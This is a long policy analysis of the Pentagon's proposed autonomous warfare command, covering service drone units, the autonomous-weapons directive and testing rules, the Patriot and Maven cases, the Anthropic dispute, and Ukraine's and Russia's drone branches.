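None of the other services has announced anything as detailed as FASCOM, but the Air Force and the Navy already have drone careers. The Air Force has had a separate career for pilots of drones such as the Reaper for more than a decade. The Navy created an enlisted job, robotics warfare specialist, in 2024 and had squadrons of uncrewed boats before Hegseth took office. For these two services, Hegseth's promise of drone careers mostly means expanding what they have and making sure people in those jobs get promoted.

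The Navy's main change in 2026 was appointing a portfolio manager in August to work with West's office. That official buys uncrewed vessels but does not command them, so the Navy still needs a headquarters to serve as its component. It could give the job to an existing fleet staff, as it often does.

The Air Force may be the service most reluctant to create a new organisation. It recently cancelled a planned command for developing airmen and folded another, for planning future weapons, into its headquarters staff, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Update on recent DAF efforts*. It also kept its components for the Middle East and North America as numbered air forces, a lower tier of headquarters. The stated aim was to "minimize change-fatigue". After spending months undoing one reorganisation, the Air Force would probably prefer to give AutoWarCom a small staff inside an existing headquarters.

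The Air Force also has the drones that fit AutoWarCom least well. It wants its robot wingmen to fly with crewed fighters such as the F-35, either on strike and reconnaissance missions or as decoys, Military Times reported in 2025. A wingman trains with a particular fighter squadron and takes orders from its pilots, which would be harder if it belonged to another command. Hegseth has already left the wingmen out of the portfolio manager's remit.

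The Marine Corps set up an attack drone team at Quantico in early 2025 to develop tactics and teach them to other Marines. It is also worried about enemy drones. Colonel Andrew Konicki, who was in charge of ground-based air defence at the Marines' equipment-buying command, told Military Times that "swarms" kept him up at night. The Corps may find it easier than the Army to move people into drone units because it is small and has no separate bureaucracy for tanks, which it gave up several years ago. But it would also feel the loss of each battalion more.

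The Senate's bill leaves out the Space Force, but Hegseth's promise covers it. The Space Force's component could be very small. The one it opened in Indo-Pacific Command in 2022 started with about twenty people. A team of that size could make sure AutoWarCom's drones get the satellite links they need, which may be all the job requires.

### Where the people and units would come from

In October Myers said that funding and force structure could hinder AutoWarCom. "Force structure" is the military's term for the units a service has and the number of people in each. Congress sets the size of each service every year, so to create a 600-person drone battalion, the Army has to take soldiers from other units or persuade Congress to pay for more.

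The headquarters will also need people. Space Command had about 570 military staff posts in 2024, besides its civilian ones, nearly as many as the Army's drone battalion has. If AutoWarCom were as big, it would need officers and sergeants who already know drones. The services have few of them, and each one sent to write plans at a joint headquarters stops training a unit. The components would need their own staff too. Hegseth also plans to cut the number of generals and admirals, so the services have to find leaders for the new commands while closing other senior posts.

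The Army also has difficulty paying for the units. In an April 2025 memo, the Department of Defense (2025) told it to fund its transformation "within existing resources" by cancelling or cutting programmes and equipment, including crewed aircraft, surplus vehicles and outdated drones. Later that year Dan Driscoll, then the Army secretary, planned to move $48 billion over five years from old programmes into drones, air defences and long-range weapons, according to Fox News' *Army secretary praises soldiers who reacted to Fort Stewart shooting, saved victims*. The Pentagon requested more than that for DAWG for 2027 alone. General Clark, who commands the Army in the Pacific, told Breaking Defense that stopgap funding was his command's "biggest challenge".

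Some of this work overlaps. Task Force Easy, Fort Rucker, Fort Benning and the special forces school are all now teaching soldiers to use drones and robots or writing tactics for them. FASCOM will add its own concepts, and under the Senate's bill AutoWarCom would run joint training. Some duplication is useful while nobody knows the best tactics, because several schools will try more ideas than one. It becomes wasteful when a soldier learns one set of controls and radio procedures at Fort Benning and then has to learn another to work with a Marine unit. Even with a small staff, AutoWarCom could help by setting only the standards that everyone must share.

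The harder choice is which units to hand over. Suppose the Army creates an autonomous missile battalion for one of its corps. If Hegseth assigns it to AutoWarCom, the corps commander may have to plan without it. If it stays with the corps, AutoWarCom could influence its training and equipment but not command it. LaNeve's decision to build these formations at corps level suggests that the Army expects to keep them. In that case, the Army's component would give AutoWarCom expertise and experimental units but few forces ready to fight.

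Hegseth answers doubts about the services by saying that they believe in the concept. His best evidence so far is that the Army acted within a day. But FASCOM is a converted headquarters, and the Army has not publicly named a combat unit that it would transfer to AutoWarCom. The secretaries who joined Hegseth at AUSA are political appointees who can lose their jobs if they oppose him, so their support is weak evidence of what the generals and admirals will give up. Telle and LaNeve are only acting officials, and their successors could set other priorities. Hegseth can overrule a reluctant service and assign its units to AutoWarCom himself, but he would first have to decide which existing commander should lose them.

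## Rules, testing and human judgment in autonomous weapons

Whichever units AutoWarCom gets, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs how their weapons may choose targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the policy in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks reissued it in January 2023. President Trump ordered Hegseth to update it by early September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules AutoWarCom would start with.

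### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not ban autonomous weapons. It classifies weapons by how much a person has decided before they attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive counts a particular column of tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. If an operator picks out a column on video and ten drones divide its tanks among themselves, the drones are semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends them to attack any T-72 they find in a valley, they are autonomous, even if the operator can watch them and call off an attack.

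Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for carrying the phrase over from its 2012 policy without clarifying it. One reason for the vagueness is that a gun with seconds to stop a missile needs different supervision from a drone that searches for hours near a town. But without a definition, outsiders have almost no way to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

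Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One said that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. "In the loop" normally means that a person approves each attack. The directive does not require this, and an autonomous weapon, by definition, attacks without that approval.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops get them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the research under secretary for the first and the acquisition under secretary for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the area and time its commander intended, and that it will stop or prompt an operator for input if it can't. They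 also check that testers have planned for an enemy who tries to fool it.

Four kinds of weapon can skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, from sudden or mass attacks by hitting objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend drones by hitting objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

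Most of the drones the Pentagon is buying now would therefore not need the three officials' review. A LUCAS that flies to coordinates someone has chosen is semi-autonomous. The directive may not cover a quadcopter that a pilot steers all the way to its target, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. But if new software let that quadcopter find its own targets, the Pentagon would have to treat it as a new autonomous weapon and review it twice, which depends on someone noticing what the update does.

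The officials can also ask Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver does not remove the separate requirements for testing and legal review. The public can't tell how often these reviews or waivers happen. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

Breaking Defense found that people who work on military robots mostly liked the 2023 rewrite. It grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on the weapons.

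### What Trump ordered in June

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing military AI. The White House and the national cyber director were then to review the methods before any publication.

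The Pentagon may have finished some of this work in private. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, and the testing methods may be secret too. But the Pentagon could not easily hide a rewrite of the directive from Congress, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing it.

NSPM-11 leaves open what the new directive should contain. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that their AI is reliable and that people can monitor and correct it. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memo. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the memo and an earlier order on AI security as a turn toward more caution. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the memo makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable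 for AI.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, was worried about the speed. In a letter of 12 June he asked Hegseth how the revised policy would prevent friendly fire, and whether DAWG had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS reported that he had received no reply about a week later. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons but thought Congress should write the human role into law.

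A yearly review is reasonable in itself. A 2025 essay published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies recommended a revision every two or three years, and AI has advanced faster since then. But the Pentagon could use a yearly review to loosen the policy as well as tighten it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made this point to the armed services committees, noting that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote.

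The Pentagon also has a quicker way to set aside its own rules. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI down, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board seems to have the power to waive it, though whether it would is unknown.

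The Senate's defence bill would put the reviews into law, along with a list of required features for autonomous weapons, such as a way for a person to stop an attack and a record of how the software chose each target. It would also set up a central file of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that Republicans on the committee accepted most of these provisions from a Democratic bill. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Both bills are held up by the wider fight over the defence budget and the war.

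### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* argues that targeting software should count as an autonomous weapon, and that the update to the directive will matter only if it changes the definition. According to the paper, officials tend to apply the current definition to the drone, although software outside the drone may soon choose the target, pick the drone and time the attack.

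One example shows what this would change. Suppose targeting software combines satellite images with an old list of military sites, and marks a building as a drone workshop. It assigns a LUCAS to the building's coordinates. But the workshop closed years ago, and the building is now a school. (Early in the war with Iran, American forces did hit a girls' school that they had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data, NOTUS wrote. It is not clear that AI chose the target.)

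| What people do | Directive 3000.09 | CSIS definition |
|---|---|---|
| An officer examines the building and orders the strike | Semi-autonomous, with no senior review | Not autonomous |
| An officer approves 200 targets at once, including the building | Semi-autonomous on paper | Not autonomous on paper |
| The software launches the drone itself | Probably autonomous, but officials could treat the LUCAS alone as the weapon | Autonomous |

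CSIS is right about the last case, because the LUCAS drone has chosen nothing itself and a review of the drone alone would miss the part that made the mistake. The present text can probably cover this, since the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as the weapon together with the equipment it needs to work. But an official in a hurry could read it as covering only the weapon, and a clearer definition would prevent that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favoured an update, though a smaller one.

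The definition is little help in the intermediate case, which I think officers are most likely to face soon. A person has approved the strike, so the system isn't autonomous under either text, but he may have considered the school for only three seconds.

The House bill comes closer to dealing with it, with an amendment that calls for a policy on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension to mission planning a "big change", according to the magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

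CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". That is much broader than its definition and could include software that plans fuel deliveries. If three senior officials had to approve every large update to such programs, they would either delay the updates or sign off without reading them. Reviewing only the functions that find, rank or assign targets would be more workable.

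### Who would check AutoWarCom's weapons

Directive 3000.09 already applies to combatant commands, but it gives them a small role. An ordinary combatant commander must use autonomous weapons as their testers and reviewers intended, and needs approval to modify them to do more. The services and defence agencies design the weapons, test them, arrange the legal reviews and submit them to the senior officials. Special Operations Command is the only combatant command with those duties.

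If AutoWarCom only advises on drones that the services buy, nothing needs to change. If it develops its own drones, Hegseth would have to add the command to the list or leave the paperwork with a service that may know less about the weapon. None of the milestones in the November memo that Vincent reported deals with weapon reviews or independent testing.

The Senate also wants to give the command special powers over testing. AutoWarCom could then help to choose a drone, test it and send it to the troops, with its commander under pressure to show results at each step. These would be the remaining checks:

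| Check | Who carries it out | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | A director who reports to Hegseth and Congress | Must approve test plans only for major programmes and others put on its list |
| Legal review | Military and Pentagon lawyers | Covers the weapon's lawfulness, and depends on others for the test data |
| Senior review | Three senior officials | Skips semi-autonomous weapons, and Feinberg can waive it |
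| Congress | Committees and GAO | Often learns about a problem after troops have the weapon |

The test office is the most useful of these, because its staff know how to design a hard test and have no stake in selling drones. But a $5,000 quadcopter rarely counts as a major programme, so the office has to choose which cheap drones to oversee. Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half in May 2025, to 46, and the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut its budget by two-thirds, Liang reported. The Senate bill would give the office more work on autonomous weapons.

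A simple safeguard would be to let AutoWarCom run as many tests as it likes, but require someone outside the command to see the raw data and approve any software that selects targets.

### How much testing is enough

Testing should be faster, supporters argue, because enemy jammers could make a drone useless before its tests are finished, and soldiers go without it in the meantime. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is fielding autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from each attack. It wants the United States to experiment now in its own exercises, where a mistake is much less likely to kill anyone. Some failures are also affordable when drones are cheap, since the Pentagon loses only a few thousand dollars if one misses and hits an empty field.

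The case against is about failures that do serious harm. Gallego (2026) warned that an accident involving an ally could lose the United States the use of bases or airspace, and that an enemy might trick a hastily built system into causing one. Thousands of drones with the same software may also all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas if one soldier mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the next may not.

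Rare errors are also hard to find by testing. Suppose a drone flies 300 realistic trials and never picks a wrong target. Its error rate could still be as high as 1%, according to a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of error-free trials to get an upper limit with 95% confidence. If the Pentagon then used 60,000 of these drones, up to 600 could attack the wrong target. Testers would need 30,000 error-free trials to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

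For comparison, each model at the second Drone Dominance Gauntlet flew about 81 sorties on average. That is enough to show whether a quadcopter can fly 15 km. But if the quadcopters had chosen their own targets, 81 flights without an error would not have ruled out a true error rate of nearly 4%.

Simulation can provide many more trials, but only of situations the programmers thought of. After a large software update, some earlier trials no longer count, which is a problem for a command created to update quickly. Directive 3000.09 calls for retesting after changes and suggests using automated tools. Good automated tests would help both sides of this argument, since the Pentagon could run them overnight after each update.

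Targeting software therefore needs slower and more independent testing than a new radio does, and two older systems show why.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Tucker (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that AutoWarCom is "not starting from scratch". The Patriot air defence system has been able to pick out and fire at targets automatically for decades. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

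The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising such a missile were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, probably wasn't working. The battery lacked much of its communications equipment, so the crew could not compare their screen with the wider picture of the air war. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited a little longer.

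On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its computers showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado incident, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers readied in case they were needed. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

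The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended and had almost certainly destroyed at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign. Engineers had designed the Patriot to face large numbers of enemy missiles, but the Army used it where nearly everything in the air was friendly, so even a small error rate was dangerous.

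Engineers had tested the Patriot for years, and people supervised it in both cases. So a human operator is a weak safeguard if he has one minute to decide, has poor information and has been trained to believe the machine is usually right. Under today's directive, the Patriot would probably be exempt from senior review because it is a supervised defence against sudden attack. AutoWarCom would need to test the crew and the software together, in the conditions where they will fight.

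### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff choose targets and assign weapons to them, though people still approve the strikes.

The best-known public measurement of Maven's accuracy comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers there correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so these figures probably don't describe the system today. The drop in snow is still relevant because software that does well on average can do badly in the conditions where the next war is fought.

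Maven spread because it saves a lot of labour. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using it could do the work that took a targeting staff of about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on its main contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Feinberg made it a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget, according to CSIS.

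This speed puts pressure on the person who approves the strikes. Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to NOTUS, or one every 86 seconds. Careful checks are still possible at that rate. If each target took 15 minutes to examine, the checks would take 250 hours, or about eleven people working around the clock. Unlike a Patriot crew, a headquarters attacking buildings can often get more time for checks by adding people. Whether to add them is a staffing choice, and it is tempting not to, because the software's main selling point is that it needs fewer people.

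### The dispute with Anthropic

Claude had a role in the war even though the Pentagon was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, Liang reported. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Under the usual definitions, a system that helps staff draw up a target list for people to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon, so the dispute depended on the line between fully autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI, which CSIS wants to redraw.

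In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. As of mid-November the September ruling stood.

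The Pentagon reasonably worries that a supplier could switch off military software during a battle. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to prevent this and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. The government treats both kinds of supplier as risks, but one that can disable a system is different from one that refuses, before signing, to sell it for a particular use.

As a result, contracts for AutoWarCom will probably contain few limits on autonomous weapons. Limits will have to come instead from the directive, which the Pentagon can change, or from Congress, which has not yet passed any. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to add limits to this year's defence bill.

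### The UN talks

International rules are further off. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that a growing number of governments and campaign groups wanted to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

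The governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a slower process, with five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Supporters of a treaty could write one without the United States and Russia, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, but it would not apply to those two countries, which are among the most likely to use autonomous weapons.

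Even a non-binding text could have some effect, because allies might refuse to host or operate alongside American weapons that did not meet its standards. But it would come too late to shape the command's design, because the experts' two years run until late 2028 and AutoWarCom is supposed to open in October 2027.

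## Whether drones need a command of their own

The dispute is over whether a separate four-star headquarters would help the American military use drones well. Both sides can cite Ukraine, which has a separate drone branch but also keeps many drone units inside ordinary brigades.

### The case for a command

Hegseth's stated reason for the command is that the Pentagon's buying system can't keep pace with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The programmes are scattered. Hegseth had to order an inventory of them in a June memo, and the Army had four offices managing its ground robots and aircraft.

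The services also learn more slowly when their drone programmes are scattered. If a platoon in the Gulf discovers that its drone loses video near a certain type of jammer, nobody has the job of warning a Marine unit in the Pacific with the same drone. A command that ran training and tactics for all the services could pass the warning on within days.

The third complaint is that drones have no senior advocate. The best American evidence for it is the Army's decision to end its experiment with a drone battalion in Europe. A bipartisan group of lawmakers asked the Army why it was ending the experiment, according to the Associated Press, but the order had already gone out. A four-star officer with direct access to Hegseth could have objected earlier, and might have been able to place the battalion elsewhere.

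The Senate Armed Services Committee considered leaving drones to the existing services and commands before it proposed a new one. Ukraine's separate drone branch and Russia's, founded in 2025, both influenced the proposal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Congressional officials wanted a command for control as well as speed, and expected it to provide "guardrails".

### The case against

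*A Drone Combatant Command*, an opinion article in Autonomy Global by a former member of Central Command's staff, argues that uncrewed systems "are tools, not a theater or a domain". On this view, Cyber Command exists because cyberspace is a place where countries fight and no regional commander could own it. Nobody has proposed an Artillery Command, and the article warns that if every important technology got a four-star headquarters, an AI Command would be next.

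The rule has at least one large exception, since Strategic Command exists mainly because of one class of weapon, nuclear weapons. But those are few, and presidents want very tight control over them, whereas drones are useful partly because a sergeant can launch one without asking anybody. Whether drones need their own command therefore depends less on whether they are "tools" than on which of them would benefit from central control.

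Three retired Air Force generals explained in the article why they opposed a drone command. James Poss said the services were responsible for getting more drones and the regional commanders for using them. Houston Cantwell, who flew both the F-16 and the Reaper, said that robot wingmen had to fit smoothly into fighter and bomber units, and underwater drones into the submarine fleet, and that a separate command would complicate both.

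Mark Loeben, who commanded a drone unit in the early 2010s, argued against adding another headquarters. He recalled that Reapers were in such demand that his team often had to coordinate with three combatant commands and the Joint Staff. His experience could also support creating a new command, because a single office with the power to decide who got the Reapers might have reduced that coordination.

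All three generals come from one service, and their examples are mostly large aircraft and submarines. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute made a similar objection about small drones, which he wants the services to use "down to the lowest levels". He thinks this would also be best for innovation. If an infantry company owns its quadcopters, its soldiers can tell the manufacturer what broke, whereas a separate command may relay the problem through a staff officer who has read a report about it.

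Other critics object to the headquarters itself. Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* quotes Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities, who said its administration would "duplicate functions provided elsewhere". Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted it would act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems". Logan's point is a good answer to the complaint about advocates, because an officer whose budget and status depend on drones will rarely tell Congress that artillery would do the job better.

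The same article quotes Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, who thinks entrenched interests would make the command hard to close. Joint Forces Command is a partial counterexample, since President Obama closed it with a short memo. But Gary Sampson, a retired Marine intelligence officer, pointed out that a command's functions and staff tend to move elsewhere when it closes. Joint Forces Command's training and experiments, for example, largely went to the Joint Staff.

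Setting up the command will also take time. If Cancian is right that all of Hegseth's initiatives face a long process, the few officers who know drones well would spend that time planning a headquarters instead of training units.

### Ukraine's drone branch

Ukraine first spread drones through its army. In early 2023 its brigades formed the first assault companies for unmanned systems, and the country eventually had more than 60 drone formations, according to *Game of drones* (2025), a study by OSW, a research centre funded by the Polish government. Drones made up for shortages of artillery shells and soldiers. About a dozen operators with enough drones could hold several kilometres of front that had previously needed trench crews numbering in the dozens.

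President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of Ukraine's armed forces, in February 2024, and it started work that June. It resembles a small American service more than a combatant command because it recruits its own people and has its own brigades, though unlike an American service it also fights. AutoWarCom would have no brigades until the defence secretary took some from the services.

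Disputes inside the army continued after the branch was created. Its first commander, Vadym Sukharevskyi, proposed a "Drone Line" of strong drone units that would cover a strip 10 to 15 km deep and attack anything that moved there. OSW reports that General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, underestimated drones and at first blocked the initiative. The Drone Line started in February 2025 with five of the most effective units. A few months later, Robert Brovdi, a businessman before the war who had led one of those units, replaced Sukharevskyi, and the Drone Line joined the branch at the same time.

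Sukharevskyi had his own branch and still lost to a commander-in-chief who did not want to work with him. AutoWarCom's commander would be in a stronger position because he would answer directly to the defence secretary. But if Hegseth's successor cared less about drones, reporting directly to the secretary would help him much less.

Brovdi's drone forces make up about 2.5% of Ukraine's military, or roughly 22,500 people if Ukraine has about 900,000 in uniform. He wants to raise that share to 5%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Second drone brigade in two months* (2026). By the branch's own count, it caused about a third of Russian losses in the year to June 2026, or 13 times its share of the troops. Reuters received these figures but could not verify them. Ukraine was forming two new drone brigades in 2026 despite a shortage of soldiers.

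Drone units outside the branch still cause most of the recorded damage. In April 2026 Brovdi's units hit 10,581 Russian soldiers, or 31% of the personnel losses that Ukraine attributed to drones that month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's drone strategy leaves Russia losing more troops than it can replace*. Units in ordinary brigades and other parts of the security forces caused the remaining 69%.

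Brovdi wants to divide the work by distance. UNITED24 Media's *Three eliminated Russian battalions a day is not enough* reports that he wants the army corps to become good enough with drones to "independently cover the tactical level", meaning the fighting close to the front. His own units, which now do a good deal of the work at both levels, could then concentrate on the operational level, which includes the supply depots, air defences and headquarters farther back.

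This is a sensible split for the Pentagon to copy. An infantry company would keep its quadcopters, and a specialised force would operate the drones that fly hundreds of kilometres, which no company needs. But the mission Hegseth has given AutoWarCom covers drones of every size.

### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine also lets its units choose their equipment directly. A unit receives "e-Points" for every confirmed strike and exchanges them for drones, ground robots, jamming equipment and parts on an online marketplace called Brave1 Market. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, described the system in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drones hit over 800,000 Russian military targets*.

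In rough outline, a crew films its attack, and the unit records the hit in DELTA, the military's digital map and battle-management system. Specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology organisation, check the recording. If they accept it, the unit gets its points and orders what it wants.

Suppose two battalions fly different quadcopters along the same stretch of front, and Russian jamming defeats one model but not the other. The battalion with the better model earns more points and spends some of them on more of those quadcopters. The other battalion sees the results and switches to them. The manufacturer of the better model gets more orders without anyone in Kyiv having to write a new requirement. Fedorov says the ministry also uses the data to find successful units and technologies and spread them through the military.

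The system has weaknesses. A crew that finds targets for artillery, or watches a road so that nobody dares to use it, has fewer hits to film. Units that are already good at hitting targets can buy more drones and get further ahead, while a battalion that has just lost its best pilots earns less when it needs help most. The government can correct some of this by changing the points for each type of target, but the targets it rewards will always get extra attention. Brovdi's branch also has a benchmark that at least 30% of its targets should be people, and over 11 months 29.59% were.

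Since June 2025, brigades in the most important sectors have also been able to order first-person-view drones directly from approved suppliers through a platform called DOT-Chain Defence. The platform followed new certification rules in December 2024, which were meant to reduce the confusing variety of drones but slowed urgent purchases. OSW reports that the branch alone was using more than 250 models.

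Ordinary Ukrainian brigades use both the points and the ordering platform, so neither requires a separate branch. These are probably the parts of the Ukrainian system closest to Hegseth's promise that money and decisions would move towards the front. The Pentagon could adapt its own drone marketplaces in the same way without creating a command. In peacetime it would have few real hits to reward, but it could reward results from exercises instead.

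### What the Ukrainian figures cannot show

The people who report the hits benefit from them, because units want points and Brovdi wants a bigger branch. Brave1's checks should prevent many false claims, but Brave1 belongs to the same government, and no outside organisation checks the whole set of recordings.

Ukraine counted more than 2 million drone hits in 2026 by 19 November, including a record of over 257,000 in October, according to h.ua's *Безпілотники України уразили понад 2 млн цілей у 2026 році* (2026). The targets include armoured vehicles and command posts, but also other drones and telecommunications equipment. A hit does not always destroy the target, and OSW cites an estimate that 60 to 80% of attacks by first-person-view drones fail to do so because of armour and jamming.

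The totals leave out misses, but the branch has released enough data for a rough estimate. In about 100 days in the summer of 2025, it flew over 402,000 sorties, nearly half of them strikes, and destroyed or damaged 76,859 targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*. That is about one target for every 2.6 strike flights.

Officials also measure the contribution of drones in incompatible ways. Zelensky said that drones caused about 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026. Syrskyi attributed about 60% of all "fire damage" to drones and 40% to artillery, according to The Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi*. Both could be right if artillery mostly hits positions and equipment, or if drones kill soldiers whom shelling has driven out of trenches and those casualties are credited only to the drones.

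The branch's latest numbers don't fit easily with the earlier ones. It hit more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). If that were still a third of the soldiers hit by all of Ukraine's drone units, the total would be around 60,000, about twice the average number of killed and seriously wounded that Ukraine has reported per month for 2026. So the branch may now cause much more than a third of the losses, total losses may have jumped, or the branch may be counting lighter wounds.

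Most importantly for AutoWarCom, the figures can't show that separation made the drone units better. The branch's share of all recorded hits rose from 21% in May 2025 to 36% in July. But the branch absorbed the Drone Line during that period, and adding five of the country's best drone units would have raised its share even if they fought as before. Comparing 2.5% of the troops with a third of the losses has a similar problem, because the other 97.5% includes cooks, mechanics and air defence crews.

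A fair test would compare similar drone units inside and outside the branch that have the same supplies and fight on similar parts of the front. Ukraine may have the data for this in DELTA, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

The daily counts show that fog limits drones. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that the number of soldiers the branch hit fell from 688 on 12 November to 437 the next day, when Russia attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. Artillery can still fire in fog at a position it has already located. Grazier's worry that American troops will forget how to fight without robots is therefore reasonable, whoever commands the robots.

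### Russia's branch, and countries without one

Russia's separate drone branch is much larger than Ukraine's, if Ukrainian intelligence is right. Syrskyi said in January 2026 that it had 80,000 people and planned to reach almost 210,000 by 2030 (Euromaidan Press' *Syrskyi*, 2026). In April he said it had 101,000 and aimed for 165,500 by the end of the year (The Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces size to 165,500*).

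Brovdi gave similar numbers in May but described them differently. He counted 114,000 people assigned to unmanned systems across Russia's armed forces and thought there might be 168,000 by the end of the year, according to *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops* (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026). Russia would have to add about 7,000 people a month, the same rate as in the previous four months, so the increase is plausible. But if his count includes drone crews in ordinary regiments, it doesn't show how far Russia has separated drone crews from other units.

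Brovdi accuses Russia of copying Ukraine's drone forces, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*. He may well be right, as Russian generals have good reason to watch Ukraine closely. Copying would show that they believe in a separate branch, but it is weaker evidence that the branch works. Rubicon, the Russian unit that impressed Major General Marks, helped push Ukraine out of the Kursk region in early 2025, before Russia had set up its branch. Its success might owe as much to its fibre-optic drones, which Ukraine couldn't jam, as to its organisation.

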